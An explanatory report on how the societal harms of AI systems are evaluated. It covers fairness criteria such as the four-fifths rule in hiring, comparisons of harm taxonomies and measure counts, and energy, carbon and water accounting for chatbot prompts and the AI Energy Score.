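# Criteria for Evaluating the Societal Harms of AI Systems: Energy, Data, Privacy, Fairness, Safety and Accountability

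## What counts as a harm and how a criterion is built

Evaluating the societal harm of AI systems means finding out what damage they do, or could do, to people, communities and the environment, and deciding how much of it is acceptable. Researchers, auditors, government agencies and developers all take part, using methods that range from reading electricity meters to sending out questionnaires. Regulation has begun to depend on the results. The European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology call for ways to measure harm and for limits on what a system may do.

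Nobody has settled which harms belong on the list. Solaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, drew up a guide with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, because they found no official standard for which impacts to evaluate or how to evaluate them. Their guide has seven categories for the technology alone. Other schemes have five types of harm, or eleven ethical principles. Six broad categories cover most of the ground, and a typical harm in each might look like this:

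- Energy: the electricity and water that go into building and running a system, and the emissions that follow. A town's wells run low because a data centre draws its cooling water from the same source.
- Data: the use of other people's writing, pictures and labour to train a system. A worker reads descriptions of violence all day in order to label them, and can no longer sleep.
- Privacy: the exposure of personal information. A chatbot gives a stranger somebody's home address, which was in its training text.
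- Fairness: worse treatment, or worse performance, for some groups than for others. A hiring tool turns down a qualified woman and passes a man with the same record.
- Safety: behaviour that injures someone, or helps someone else to do so. A user takes a dose of medicine that a chatbot got wrong.
- Accountability: the absence of anyone who must explain, correct or pay for what a system did. A rejected applicant asks for the reason, and neither the employer nor the vendor of the tool can give one.

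One event can count as several of these harms. The leaked address is a privacy harm, and it is also a safety harm if a stalker uses it. The rejected applicant may have lost a job unfairly and have nobody to complain to. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes this combination in screening tools that turn away qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot adequately explain.

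### From attribute to harm

In each illustration somebody ends up worse off, but most evaluations measure something that happens before the harm. The vocabulary for these earlier steps comes from system safety engineering, which studies how accidents arise from the workings of a whole system, including its operators. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) applied this vocabulary to 791 published measures of AI ethics. It has five terms, and a hiring tool can illustrate all of them.

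Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen applications. The tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B.

An attribute is an observable property of a system or of one of its parts. In this example, it is how the tool's selections are distributed across the two groups. A measure is a defined procedure that assigns a number or a grade to the attribute. The usual measure in hiring is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, which here is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. A criterion is a measure together with a rule for which values are acceptable, and its threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. (Rismani and colleagues use "criterion" for the rule alone.) If the rule is that the ratio must be at least 0.8, the tool fails, and it would have needed to select 40 people from group A to pass.

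A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. In the hiring case, the hazard is that one group gets fewer chances than the other. Harm is what people go through as a result, such as months without work for somebody who could have done the job.

Any step in the chain can fail, including the step from attribute to measure. If the tool had selected 3 and 5 applicants out of 100, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the rejection rates would be 97 and 95 per cent, which most people would call nearly equal. Choosing the ratio over the difference therefore involves a judgement about what unfairness is. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A hazard can also occur without causing harm, for instance if a recruiter reads every application and overrules the tool.

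The threshold is often the weakest part of a criterion. One privacy measure, the k-value, is the size of the smallest group of people whose records in a dataset look alike. At k = 5, anyone who tries to single out a person by the listed details is left with at least five candidates. A low k is clearly a hazard, because somebody could identify individuals, but the definition of k gives no reason to accept 5 and reject 4. Energy per item processed, which is a machine's power draw divided by its throughput, has no built-in threshold either. Somebody has to choose acceptable values for both measures, and as Rismani and colleagues point out, those values depend on the application, the users and how much risk people will tolerate.

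### What a ratio of 0.6 establishes

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the federal agency that enforces US law against job discrimination, set a threshold for hiring in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The EEOC's later guidance, *Title VII and AI* (2023), covers how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

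The example's ratio of 0.6 is well below the line, and chance is a poor explanation for it. If the tool really passed both groups at the same rate of 40 per cent, a gap of 20 or more selections would come up about once in 200 pools of this size. With only ten applicants in each group, selections of 3 and 5 give the same ratio, but a gap at least that big would come up about half the time. Under the guidelines, a large gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and agencies may then look at results over a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere. Agencies may also find adverse impact when the ratio is above the line, if the difference is significant in both practical and statistical terms. For example, selections of 4,500 and 5,000 from groups of 10,000 give a ratio of 0.9, but chance would almost never produce such a gap.

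The ratio therefore shows that the tool selected the two groups at rates different enough to need explaining, but it does not show why they differ. For example, the job might be driving a lorry, which requires a licence. If 30 applicants in group A and 50 in group B hold one, and the tool selects exactly those people, it has turned away no qualified drivers. If 50 in each group hold one, and the tool selects 30 of them from A and all 50 from B, it has turned away 20 qualified drivers, all from group A. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases. A tool with a ratio of 1.0 can also turn away qualified drivers. If it picked 50 people at random from each group, and each group had 50 licence holders, it would on average turn away 25 qualified drivers from each.

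Another possible cause is a special recruiting drive, which the guidelines say can bring in an unusual pool of applicants. Burrows, who once chaired the EEOC, points to training data that does not sufficiently reflect all workers. Telling these causes apart takes a different kind of evidence, and Burrows judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. The guidelines accept three ways of showing this: data showing that scores predict job performance, a demonstration that the test's content represents important parts of the work, or evidence that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well.

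US law also distinguishes a disparity from a wrong. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that a claimant must first show that a particular selection method causes a disparity, and the employer must then prove that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The guidelines add that an employer choosing between two methods of roughly equal validity should use the one with less adverse impact. Either side may therefore win a case in which the ratio is 0.6.

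Computer scientists left out much of this when they borrowed the rule. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) describe how the field of responsible AI took one part of the law, renamed it the "disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness software. They object that the metric carries a moral weight the original rule never had. Under the guidelines, a low ratio is a reason to investigate further, but a developer whose software marks 0.8 as a pass may well look no further.

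The four-fifths rule is being removed from federal guidance. In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a report from SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals. The vote was 2–1 and covered the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, because Congress wrote that liability into statute in 1991. National Law Review reported in July that, according to the EEOC's own summary of the plan, other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Employers lose an agreed method of defending a disparity, while private plaintiffs and state regulators can still bring a claim over one.

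The US Justice Department would go further. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the department has argued that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", a position that former agency leaders dispute. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, a newsletter from the law firm Constangy, notes that the department's opinion does not change existing law. If courts adopted the opinion, the ratio in the example would still be 0.6, but the applicant would have to prove much more before the employer had to explain anything. The consequences of failing a criterion therefore depend on the burden of proof as well as the measurement.

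### Model, system and company

Evaluators also need to specify what scored 0.6. "The AI" is too vague, because they score three different kinds of thing, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

A model is the trained program, which in this case turns an application into a number. Many current models are foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many purposes. A system in use is the model together with everything around it, including the applicants, the cut-off score and the recruiter who reads the shortlist. A company develops or deploys such systems and has policies, staff and a publication record, which no single product has.

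The ratio in the example describes the model as the employer uses it. Suppose a second employer buys the same model and sets a lower cut-off, so that 72 applicants from group A and 84 from group B get through. The ratio is now 0.86, and the system passes. The EEOC guidelines reflect this in two places. Agencies normally look first at the result of the whole selection process and, in usual circumstances, do not pursue the individual steps if the whole shows no adverse impact. Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass-or-fail screen may also be too weak to justify ranking people by their scores.

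Safety engineers treat safety as a property that emerges from the interaction of technical parts, people and organisations, so harm can occur even when every part works as intended. By the same reasoning, Rismani and colleagues warn against judging a system's fairness by a fairness score for its training data.

A grade for a company is even further removed from the applicant. An evaluator could reasonably give the vendor a high grade for its staff training, its complaints procedure and its forty other products, but that grade would not show whether this tool, with this cut-off, passed over people who could do the job.

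### Before deployment and afterwards

Before selling a model, a vendor can run it on old applications and compute selection rates, or test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that allows comparison between models. The vendor can also write an impact assessment, a structured account of likely effects. Canada's government has a tool for producing these assessments.

Solaiman and colleagues divide their guide mainly into two parts. The first covers what an evaluator can examine in a base system, one with no particular use attached: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial cost, environmental impact, and the labour of preparing data and moderating content. The second covers effects that appear only among people and institutions, such as concentration of authority, changes in work and creativity, and growing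 inequality. They warn that tests without context give only narrow insight, though such tests can still find patterns that would be unacceptable anywhere.

In the hiring case, a test on old applications could not reveal that members of group A have heard about the tool and stopped applying. If the weaker candidates were the ones who stopped, the ratio would even improve. The test also could not show what happens when most employers in a city buy the same model and applicants rejected at one firm face it again at the next. These effects take time and many users to appear, and someone has to look for them.

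It also matters who evaluates a system. A first-party evaluation is done by the developer, and a third-party evaluation by someone else. The developer has the best access to the system and the most to lose from a bad result. Solaiman and colleagues observe that developers often rely on tests their own company built, and give a language model from Meta as an example.

### Disclosure and harm

Outsiders often cannot test an AI system, so they score what its developer chooses to publish. Each item they score in an index or questionnaire is called an indicator, for example whether a company discloses the energy it used for training. Indicators like this are appealing largely because they have a clear answer.

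Disclosure and harm are different quantities, and a system that scores well on disclosure can still do more harm than one that scores badly. Suppose one vendor publishes selection rates with a ratio of 0.6 between groups, while another publishes nothing but its tool has a ratio of 0.95. An index that awards a point for publishing selection rates will rank the first vendor higher, even though its disparity is larger. Similarly, a developer that reports an enormous electricity bill in full detail earns full marks for disclosure without using any less power.

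Disclosure affects accountability because an applicant who cannot see the selection rates has little basis for challenging them. But a failure to disclose is, by itself, weak evidence of harm. Under the 1978 guidelines, the agencies may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required records only if the group is also under-represented in the job compared with the relevant labour market.

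The methods of evaluation differ in which of the six categories they can reach at all:

| Kind of evidence | What evaluators do | Categories it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Literature reviews | Count the harms and measures in published research | All six, as far as researchers have written about them |
| Physical measurement | Meter or estimate electricity, carbon and water | Energy |
| Controlled tests | Run benchmarks and staged attacks on a model | Privacy, fairness, safety |
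| Inspection of data | Examine training data and the work behind it | Data, privacy, fairness |
| Observation of systems in use | Audit a system against stated criteria, collect incidents and complaints | Mainly privacy, fairness, safety and accountability, including harms people have suffered |
| Proofs and trade-off experiments | Work out whether a system can meet two criteria at once | Any categories whose criteria conflict |
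| Disclosure scoring | Check what a developer has published | All six, but only as disclosure |
| Expert grading and questionnaires | Judge a company's practices, or ask it about them | Mainly accountability and safety |
| Composite scores | Merge several measures or indicators into one number or grade | Whichever categories went in |

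## Which harms recur in the literature and which get measured

Many lists of AI harms exist, and they seldom match. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 documents that list such risks, and the March 2026 version of the review sorts the risks into 24 kinds. The average list covers 8 of the 24, the narrowest covers one and the broadest covers 20. An evaluator who works from a single list will probably miss most of the risks that other researchers list.

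Much of the disagreement comes from how people compile lists of harms. Four of the main taxonomies each started from a different kind of material.

### Papers, experts, other lists and incidents

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, searched an index of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm", followed up citations, and added reports from outside academia, for a total of 172 sources. Two researchers recorded each description of a harm, and the team merged the descriptions into five types. Two of these types, "allocative harm" and "representational harm", were already established terms and had been among the search phrases. The team reused these terms to match existing usage, but the two types are prominent partly because the search looked for them.

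*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, a guide by Solaiman and colleagues, began with two expert workshops. At the first, experts discussed what effects systems that generate text, images, audio or video might have. At the second, they discussed whether anyone could evaluate those effects. Researchers then spent a year reviewing the literature on each category. The guide's seven categories for base systems therefore lean towards effects that can be tested. A later study of 186 developer reports uses these categories to score the reports on disclosure.

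Slattery and colleagues reviewed other people's lists. Their search and citation checks turned up 17,288 records. Software that learns from the screeners' decisions moved the most promising ones to the front, and the screeners stopped after 7,945, when relevant papers had dried up. This stage produced 43 documents, and experts' recommendations up to December 2025 added 31. To sort the 1,725 risks they extracted, the team took an existing taxonomy of language-model risks with six areas and revised it whenever something would not fit. The commonest misfits were safety failures, security holes, and failures to govern AI or to restrain competition between developers. The result has seven domains:

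- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The collection's December 2025 release added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

The fourth team, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), started from a public database of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and also drew on earlier taxonomies and human rights charters for *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. Volunteers labelled 39 of the incidents over nine rounds, making more than 1,000 annotations, and rewrote definitions where their labels differed. Annotators mark each harm as "actual" if public sources state that it happened, or "potential"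 if the sources only suggest it is likely. The taxonomy divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms.

The table shows where each of the six broad categories turns up.

| Category | Shelby and colleagues: five types | Solaiman and colleagues: seven base-system categories | Slattery and colleagues: seven domains | Abercrombie and colleagues: nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes, within societal harm | Yes, a category of its own | Yes, one of 24 subdomains | Yes, within a type for environmental harm |
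| Data | In part: labour exploitation and artists' lost income | In part: a category for data and moderation labour | In part: worse jobs and devalued creative work | Yes: labour exploitation and loss of copyright |
| Privacy | Yes, within interpersonal harm | Yes, a category of its own | Yes, a domain shared with security | Yes, within human rights |
| Fairness | Yes, three of the five types | Yes, two categories | Yes, a domain shared with toxic content | Yes: discrimination and stereotyping |
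| Safety | Yes, within interpersonal harm | In part: hateful, violent and threatening content | Yes, across several domains | Yes, mainly the physical and psychological types |
| Accountability | No | No | Yes: governance failure and lack of transparency | No; the nearest is loss of due process |

Agreement across a row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four taxonomies are not independent. Slattery and colleagues included the other three among the 74 documents they reviewed, and Abercrombie and colleagues consulted the one by Shelby's team. It is also unclear whether outsiders would sort harms the same way. Abercrombie and colleagues had tested their categories only within their own working group, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally studied whether independent users can apply theirs reliably.

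### Three kinds of unfairness

Fairness accounts for three of the five types in Shelby's taxonomy. All three names come from earlier research on machine learning.

An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups, in areas such as housing, work, credit or health care. One example is a hiring tool that passes over qualified people from one of these groups. Shelby and colleagues divide allocative harms into lost opportunities and lost money. Lost money includes the harm from pricing software that systematically shows some people higher prices for the same product.

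A representational harm occurs when a system reproduces beliefs that rank some social groups below others. One example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. This counts as a harm even if no one is refused anything. Representational harms also include leaving a group out altogether and assigning people a gender or race from their appearance without asking them.

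A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups. In one study that Shelby and colleagues cite, speech recognition software got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Affected speakers may have to change how they talk in order to use the product, and some said they felt its makers had not considered them.

One fault can cause all three. If the same speech software transcribes video interviews for an employer, its errors could keep an applicant from getting the job, and a garbled transcript could confirm a recruiter's prejudice about how the applicant's group speaks.

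The two remaining types are much broader. Interpersonal harms include privacy violations, loss of control, damage to health, and harassment or violence that technology makes easier. Societal harms include misinformation, damage to culture and politics, labour exploitation and environmental damage.

### Why energy, data and accountability come and go

All four taxonomies have a place for energy, but many others do not. Abercrombie and colleagues compared nine taxonomies, including their own, and found environmental harm in only four. Slattery and colleagues found "Socioeconomic & Environmental Harms" in over 75 per cent of documents, but this is weak evidence of how often documents cover energy, because the domain has six subdomains and a document that mentions only job losses would count towards the total.

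The gap exists partly because many people who list harms start with what a system does to its users. Electricity and water use causes harm elsewhere, often to people who have never used the system. Shelby and colleagues observe that environmental harm is a well-established subject in parts of computing, but that researchers often study it apart from other harms. General reviews can reinforce this separation. Slattery and colleagues, for example, excluded documents about a single category of risk, which would rule out a paper solely about the electricity used by data centres.

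Data raises a similar timing problem, because much of the harm from collecting and labelling training data happens before anyone uses the finished system. Only 13 per cent of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify by cause arise before deployment, compared with 62 per cent afterwards. The remaining 25 per cent span both stages or have no clear timing. The harm is also hard to find because lists of harms split it across categories. Abercrombie and colleagues put copyright under autonomy and labour exploitation under society and culture, while Shelby and colleagues treat an artist's lost income as an allocative harm. Neither list has a single entry for what AI developers take from other people.

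Whether a list of harms includes accountability depends on what the list collects. Shelby and colleagues define harm as adverse lived experience, and Abercrombie and colleagues define it as damage to third parties. Under either definition, having no one to complain to is usually a condition that makes an injury worse or leaves it without a remedy, rather than a harm in itself. Shelby and colleagues, for example, note that profiling does more damage when people have too little ability to contest decisions. Slattery and colleagues collect risks, a broader category that can include weak oversight, but even they discarded entries such as "Governance - Regulation" where the original document had not explained the risk. The seven categories in Solaiman's guide describe a system apart from any particular use, whereas accountability is mostly a property of companies and institutions.

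A category's absence from a taxonomy may therefore reflect how the taxonomy defines harm more than what its authors consider important. A list of injuries can reasonably omit accountability, but an organisation that adopts the list as its complete set of evaluation criteria will then leave accountability unevaluated.

### What researchers have tried to measure

A harm can appear in a taxonomy without anyone having worked out how to measure it. Rismani and colleagues searched computing research for measures, organising the search around eleven ethics principles: fairness, transparency, privacy, trust, freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility.

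The team searched the databases of two large computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE, for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023. Their first search terms produced over 8,000 results. After testing 108 queries, they kept 22, which returned 1,677 papers. They found 310 more through citations, and three experts recommended another 40. The team reports screening 1,618 papers after removing duplicates, although its other figures imply 1,591, a difference too small to affect the findings. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and propose a measure for a system without a physical body, which excludes robots. At least two of four researchers checked each title and abstract. The team then read 593 papers in full, and 257 met the criteria.

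The 257 papers contained 791 measures, distributed very unevenly:

| Principle | Measures | Share of 791 | What they mostly examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | The model or its output |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | The model or its output |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | The data |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | How users respond to the output |
| Sustainability | about 17 | about 2% | The whole system |
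| The other six together | about 62 | about 8% | Mostly how users respond to the output |

A few measures serve more than one principle, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent. The last row contains non-maleficence, the principle closest to safety, and responsibility, the one closest to accountability. Together, these two principles have at most about 62 measures, compared with 367 for fairness.

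Rismani and colleagues also sorted every measure by Shelby's five types of harm, which revealed a gap that sorting by principle hides. They assigned 205 measures to societal harm, all concerning information or the environment. At least 139 of these are transparency measures, such as a questionnaire asking users whether they understand how a model reaches its decisions. The team found no measures of cultural, political or socioeconomic harm, the last of which includes labour exploitation in Shelby and colleagues' scheme. Researchers had named both the exploitation of data workers and harassment and violence carried out with the help of technology as harms, but on this classification none of the 257 papers contained a way to measure them.

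The split within fairness is less informative because it partly reflects which harms researchers said they were worried about. The team assigned 198 measures to allocative harm, 104 to representational harm and 53 to quality-of-service harm. A comparison of error rates between two groups can be used to measure any of the three, and in such cases the team followed the original paper's framing.

### From a number to a harm

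Even for the well-covered principles, measures often lack a criterion for what counts as a bad result. Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9 per cent) had an explicit one. Most of these criteria concerned fairness and required some form of equality between groups or individuals. Exact equality is rarely achievable, but few papers discussed how much inequality to accept. Criteria for transparency were even vaguer. For instance, some papers held that a good explanation should be "stable" without specifying how stable.

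Most of the measures apply to one component, such as a dataset or a model. The most serious finding is that Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a component to harm that users later experienced. One of these measures, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It is a reasonable measure of a hazard, but it does not record whether anyone read the sentences or how they affected that person.

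Component measures can still be useful. Doctors measure blood pressure, which long-running studies have linked to stroke. These 257 papers offered no equivalent evidence for AI. Without such evidence, nobody can tell whether halving a HONEST score would halve the harm or make no difference to it.

Sustainability accounts for a tiny share of the measures, but 15 of its roughly 17 cover the full system, while most fairness measures cover only the model or its output. Some of the environmental papers also tracked energy or emissions through training and deployment, which made them among the few papers to include time in the measurement. None of the papers explained how its measure could support long-term monitoring.

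### How far the count holds up

The review's main weakness is its age. The database search covered papers up to August 2023, and the team stopped collecting in February 2024, so later safety benchmarks for language models are missing. Some earlier ones would not have qualified, because Rismani and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed work. The repository of Slattery and colleagues lists two such tests from 2023, SafetyBench and *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, as preprints. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that many relevant measures may exist only as preprints or remain unpublished. They also concentrated on systems built for a particular application, such as lending or recommending music, whereas much recent safety testing concerns general-purpose models.

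The eleven principles narrow the search further, so it can miss relevant work. An engineer developing a better way to measure a server's energy use has little reason to mention ethics or sustainability, and a researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack may call the work security. The small numbers for energy and safety therefore probably understate how much was being measured, even in 2023.

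The dominance of fairness is harder to overturn. Researchers would have to add about 680 measures, none of them about fairness, to bring its share down from 46.4 to 25 per cent. That is possible after three years of rapid growth, but it would nearly double the collection. The low ranking of safety could change much more easily, since a hundred more safety measures would put it ahead of trust.

Having twenty times as many measures also does not mean that fairness is twenty times better measured than energy. Energy has agreed physical units, so a few good methods for counting kilowatt-hours could serve almost everyone, but fairness has no agreed unit, and researchers keep proposing new formulas, many of which conflict. The count of 367 fairness measures probably reflects both thorough coverage and unresolved disagreement.

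These objections do less to weaken the finding that no measure was linked to experienced harm. More benchmarks would not supply that link, because a benchmark usually tests a model on its own. Researchers would have to follow the people who use the system, or who are subject to its decisions, and compare what happens to them with the earlier measurement. One good study would raise the count above zero, but it would establish the link for only one measure in one setting.

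### Attention and severity

A literature review can show which harms researchers have paid attention to and, by comparing taxonomies with measures, which problems they have named without finding a way to quantify them. It cannot rank harms by how bad they are. Slattery and colleagues say that their repository does not capture likelihood or severity. They found the welfare of AI systems in 3 per cent of frameworks and risks from several AI systems interacting in 7 per cent. These low figures could reflect trivial problems or serious new ones.

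Which harms get attention also depends on who gets to publish. Shelby and colleagues drew mainly on academic work in English, much of it from a Western perspective, and they note that their citations leave out advocacy by affected communities. Such a collection is less likely to include data workers' grievances than computer scientists' research. The incident records that Abercrombie and colleagues used are closer to actual injuries, but they too include only events that somebody noticed and reported.

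An evaluator therefore cannot use the 367 measures for fairness and 17 for sustainability to determine whether a biased hiring tool does more damage than a data centre. They would need to know how many qualified people the tool rejected and what those people lost, as well as how much water the data centre drew and who was left with too little.

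## Measuring energy, carbon and water

Although energy has agreed units, published figures for a single chatbot reply range from about 0.04 to 19 watt-hours (Wh). Some of that spread comes from differences in model and reply length. Much of the rest comes from what people chose to count and how busy the machine was when they measured it.

### From chip power to carbon and water

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. Chatbots run on servers full of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). One server answers many people at once, so each reply accounts for a slice of its time. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, calculate the energy in that slice as follows:

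energy per reply (Wh) = PUE × P × L ÷ (3.6 × T)

P is the server's power draw in kilowatts. L is the length of the reply in tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. T is the number of tokens the server produces per second for all its users. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules into watt-hours. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the energy a whole data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The energy that doesn't reach the equipment is used mainly for cooling and lost in power conversion.

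Suppose a server with eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws 7.14 kW and produces 2,000 tokens a second. A 300-token reply takes up 0.15 seconds of the server's time and uses 1.07 kilojoules, or 0.30 Wh. With a PUE of 1.1, the facility uses 0.33 Wh for that reply.

A low PUE shows that a site uses little energy on overhead relative to computing, but it is a poor guide to the site's total energy use. If a data centre uses 100 kWh for computing and 10 kWh for cooling, its PUE is 1.10. If better software cuts computing to 80 kWh and cooling stays at 10 kWh, the PUE worsens to 1.125, even though total use falls from 110 to 90 kWh.

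Emissions follow from the facility's energy:

emissions (g CO2e) = facility energy (kWh) × emission factor (g CO2e per kWh) + hardware share (g CO2e)

CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The emission factor is the CO2e released in generating one kilowatt-hour of electricity. The hardware share is mostly the emissions from making the chips and servers, divided among the replies they produce.

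The usual formula for water is similar:

water (litres) = computing energy (kWh) × WUE (litres per kWh)

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water a data centre uses on site per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, which excludes the overhead counted in PUE.

### One Gemini prompt, counted several ways

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, took readings from the power supplies of the servers behind Gemini, Google's AI assistant. For May 2025 they put the median text prompt at 0.24 Wh. The total grows as the boundary widens:

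| What the figure counts | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips only, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |
| AI chips only, across all data centres | 0.14 |
| Plus the servers' ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 |
| Plus machines standing idle in reserve | 0.22 |
| Plus cooling and other overhead | 0.24 |

The widest boundary gives an energy figure 2.4 times that of the narrowest for the same product in the same month. Energy use also depends on the data centre. Google's data centres average a PUE of 1.09, while an industry report cited in *Beyond PUE* (2026) gives an average of 1.56. At a PUE of 1.56, the same 0.22 Wh of computing would need 0.34 Wh in total.

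Carbon depends even more on the accounting. Under market-based accounting, a company that buys clean electricity can use the lower emissions of the power it has contracted for. Location-based accounting ignores those contracts and uses the average emissions of the grids where the data centres are. Google's factors for 2024 were 94 g/kWh market-based and 345 g/kWh location-based. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based factor and added 0.010 g, mainly for hardware:

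| Emission factor | Electricity only | With hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 94 g/kWh (Google, market-based) | 0.023 g | 0.033 g, published as 0.03 g |
| 345 g/kWh (Google, location-based) | 0.083 g | 0.093 g |
| 400 g/kWh (illustrative grid) | 0.096 g | 0.106 g |

A grid at 400 g/kWh is about as carbon-intensive as an efficient gas-fired power station. Running the prompt on such a grid would roughly triple its published footprint, with no change to the model. The choice of emission factor also changes how important hardware looks, since it makes up about 30 per cent of the market-based total but only 11 per cent of the location-based one.

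Location-based figures are a better basis than market-based ones for comparing two AI systems, because they keep a company's skill at buying electricity separate from how much electricity its system needs. Market-based accounting rewards companies for paying for clean power, but a company with a wind power contract may still run its servers when the wind isn't blowing.

Google's figure leaves out training, the networks that carry a prompt to the data centre, and the user's phone or laptop. An evaluator can add training by dividing its energy by the number of prompts the model answers over its lifetime, but that number is unknown until the model is retired. If training took 50 GWh and the model answered 500 billion prompts, training would add 0.1 Wh to each. If the model answered only 50 billion, training would add 1 Wh to each, which is four times Google's published figure.

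The reported median of 0.24 Wh is one model's average energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A user who pastes a long report into that model may use far more than 0.24 Wh, and the published figure would not show it.

### Which water counts

The Gemini prompt uses 0.22 Wh of computing energy, which at Google's WUE of 1.15 litres per kWh works out to 0.25 millilitres of water. Google's published figure is 0.26 millilitres, a difference due to rounding. Both figures cover water consumed, which is water that the data centre takes in and does not return, mostly because it evaporates. On average Google consumes 80 per cent of the water it withdraws, so counting withdrawals would raise the figure by a quarter.

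The larger omission is water used outside the data centre. Power stations evaporate water for cooling, hydroelectric reservoirs lose it to the air, and chip factories use it too. If the power stations supplying this prompt consumed 2 litres per kWh, they would add 0.48 millilitres, nearly twice the amount used on site. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that make such estimates for whole regions. Applying their different design choices to one US case gave estimates that varied about 24-fold.

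A "closed-loop" cooling system may still use water. The sealed circuit that cools the servers may pass its heat to an open cooling tower, where water evaporates continuously. Even a fully sealed system may need water to fill it. Masanet explains that "dry" coolers avoid evaporation by blowing outside air over hot pipes, which works well if the chips can tolerate warm coolant. With coolant at 45°C, dry coolers can work in outside air as hot as 40°C. On hotter days, the operator has to run chillers, which use more electricity.

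### How the AI Energy Score works

Google's measurements require access to Google's servers. The AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce, is a test that outsiders can run. It began in February 2025 with ratings for 166 models, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025). The procedure has five steps:

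1. Choose one of ten tasks: generating text, summarising, finding answers in a passage, classifying text, comparing sentences, classifying images, detecting objects, recognising speech, generating images or captioning images.
2. Assemble 1,000 items for the task, drawn equally from three existing datasets.
3. Run the model on H100 chips, one item at a time, and repeat the whole set ten times.
4. Average the GPU energy over the ten runs. The software also records processor and memory energy, but the score ignores it.
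5. Convert the result into one to five stars, with five for the lowest energy use. Text generators compete only within one of three size classes.

A company that wants to keep its model private can run the test in a sealed software container and upload the logs. The star rating doesn't measure how well the model did the task, so a model that answers badly but uses little electricity can get all five stars.

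The documentation describes the last step in two incompatible ways. One sentence divides the range of energy use into five equal bands. The next gives five stars to the 20 per cent of models that use the least. Suppose five models use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 Wh:

| Energy use | Stars by equal bands | Stars by fifths of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Wh | 5 | 5 |
| 2 Wh | 5 | 4 |
| 3 Wh | 5 | 3 |
| 4 Wh | 5 | 2 |
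| 100 Wh | 1 | 1 |

Each equal band is 19.8 Wh wide, so the four low-energy models all fall into the lowest band. The project's December 2025 leaderboard uses this method. One group of five reasoning models used 547, 1,479, 9,462, 11,811 and 12,791 Wh per 1,000 queries and received 5, 5, 2, 1 and 1 stars. Ranking them by fifths would have given them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 stars.

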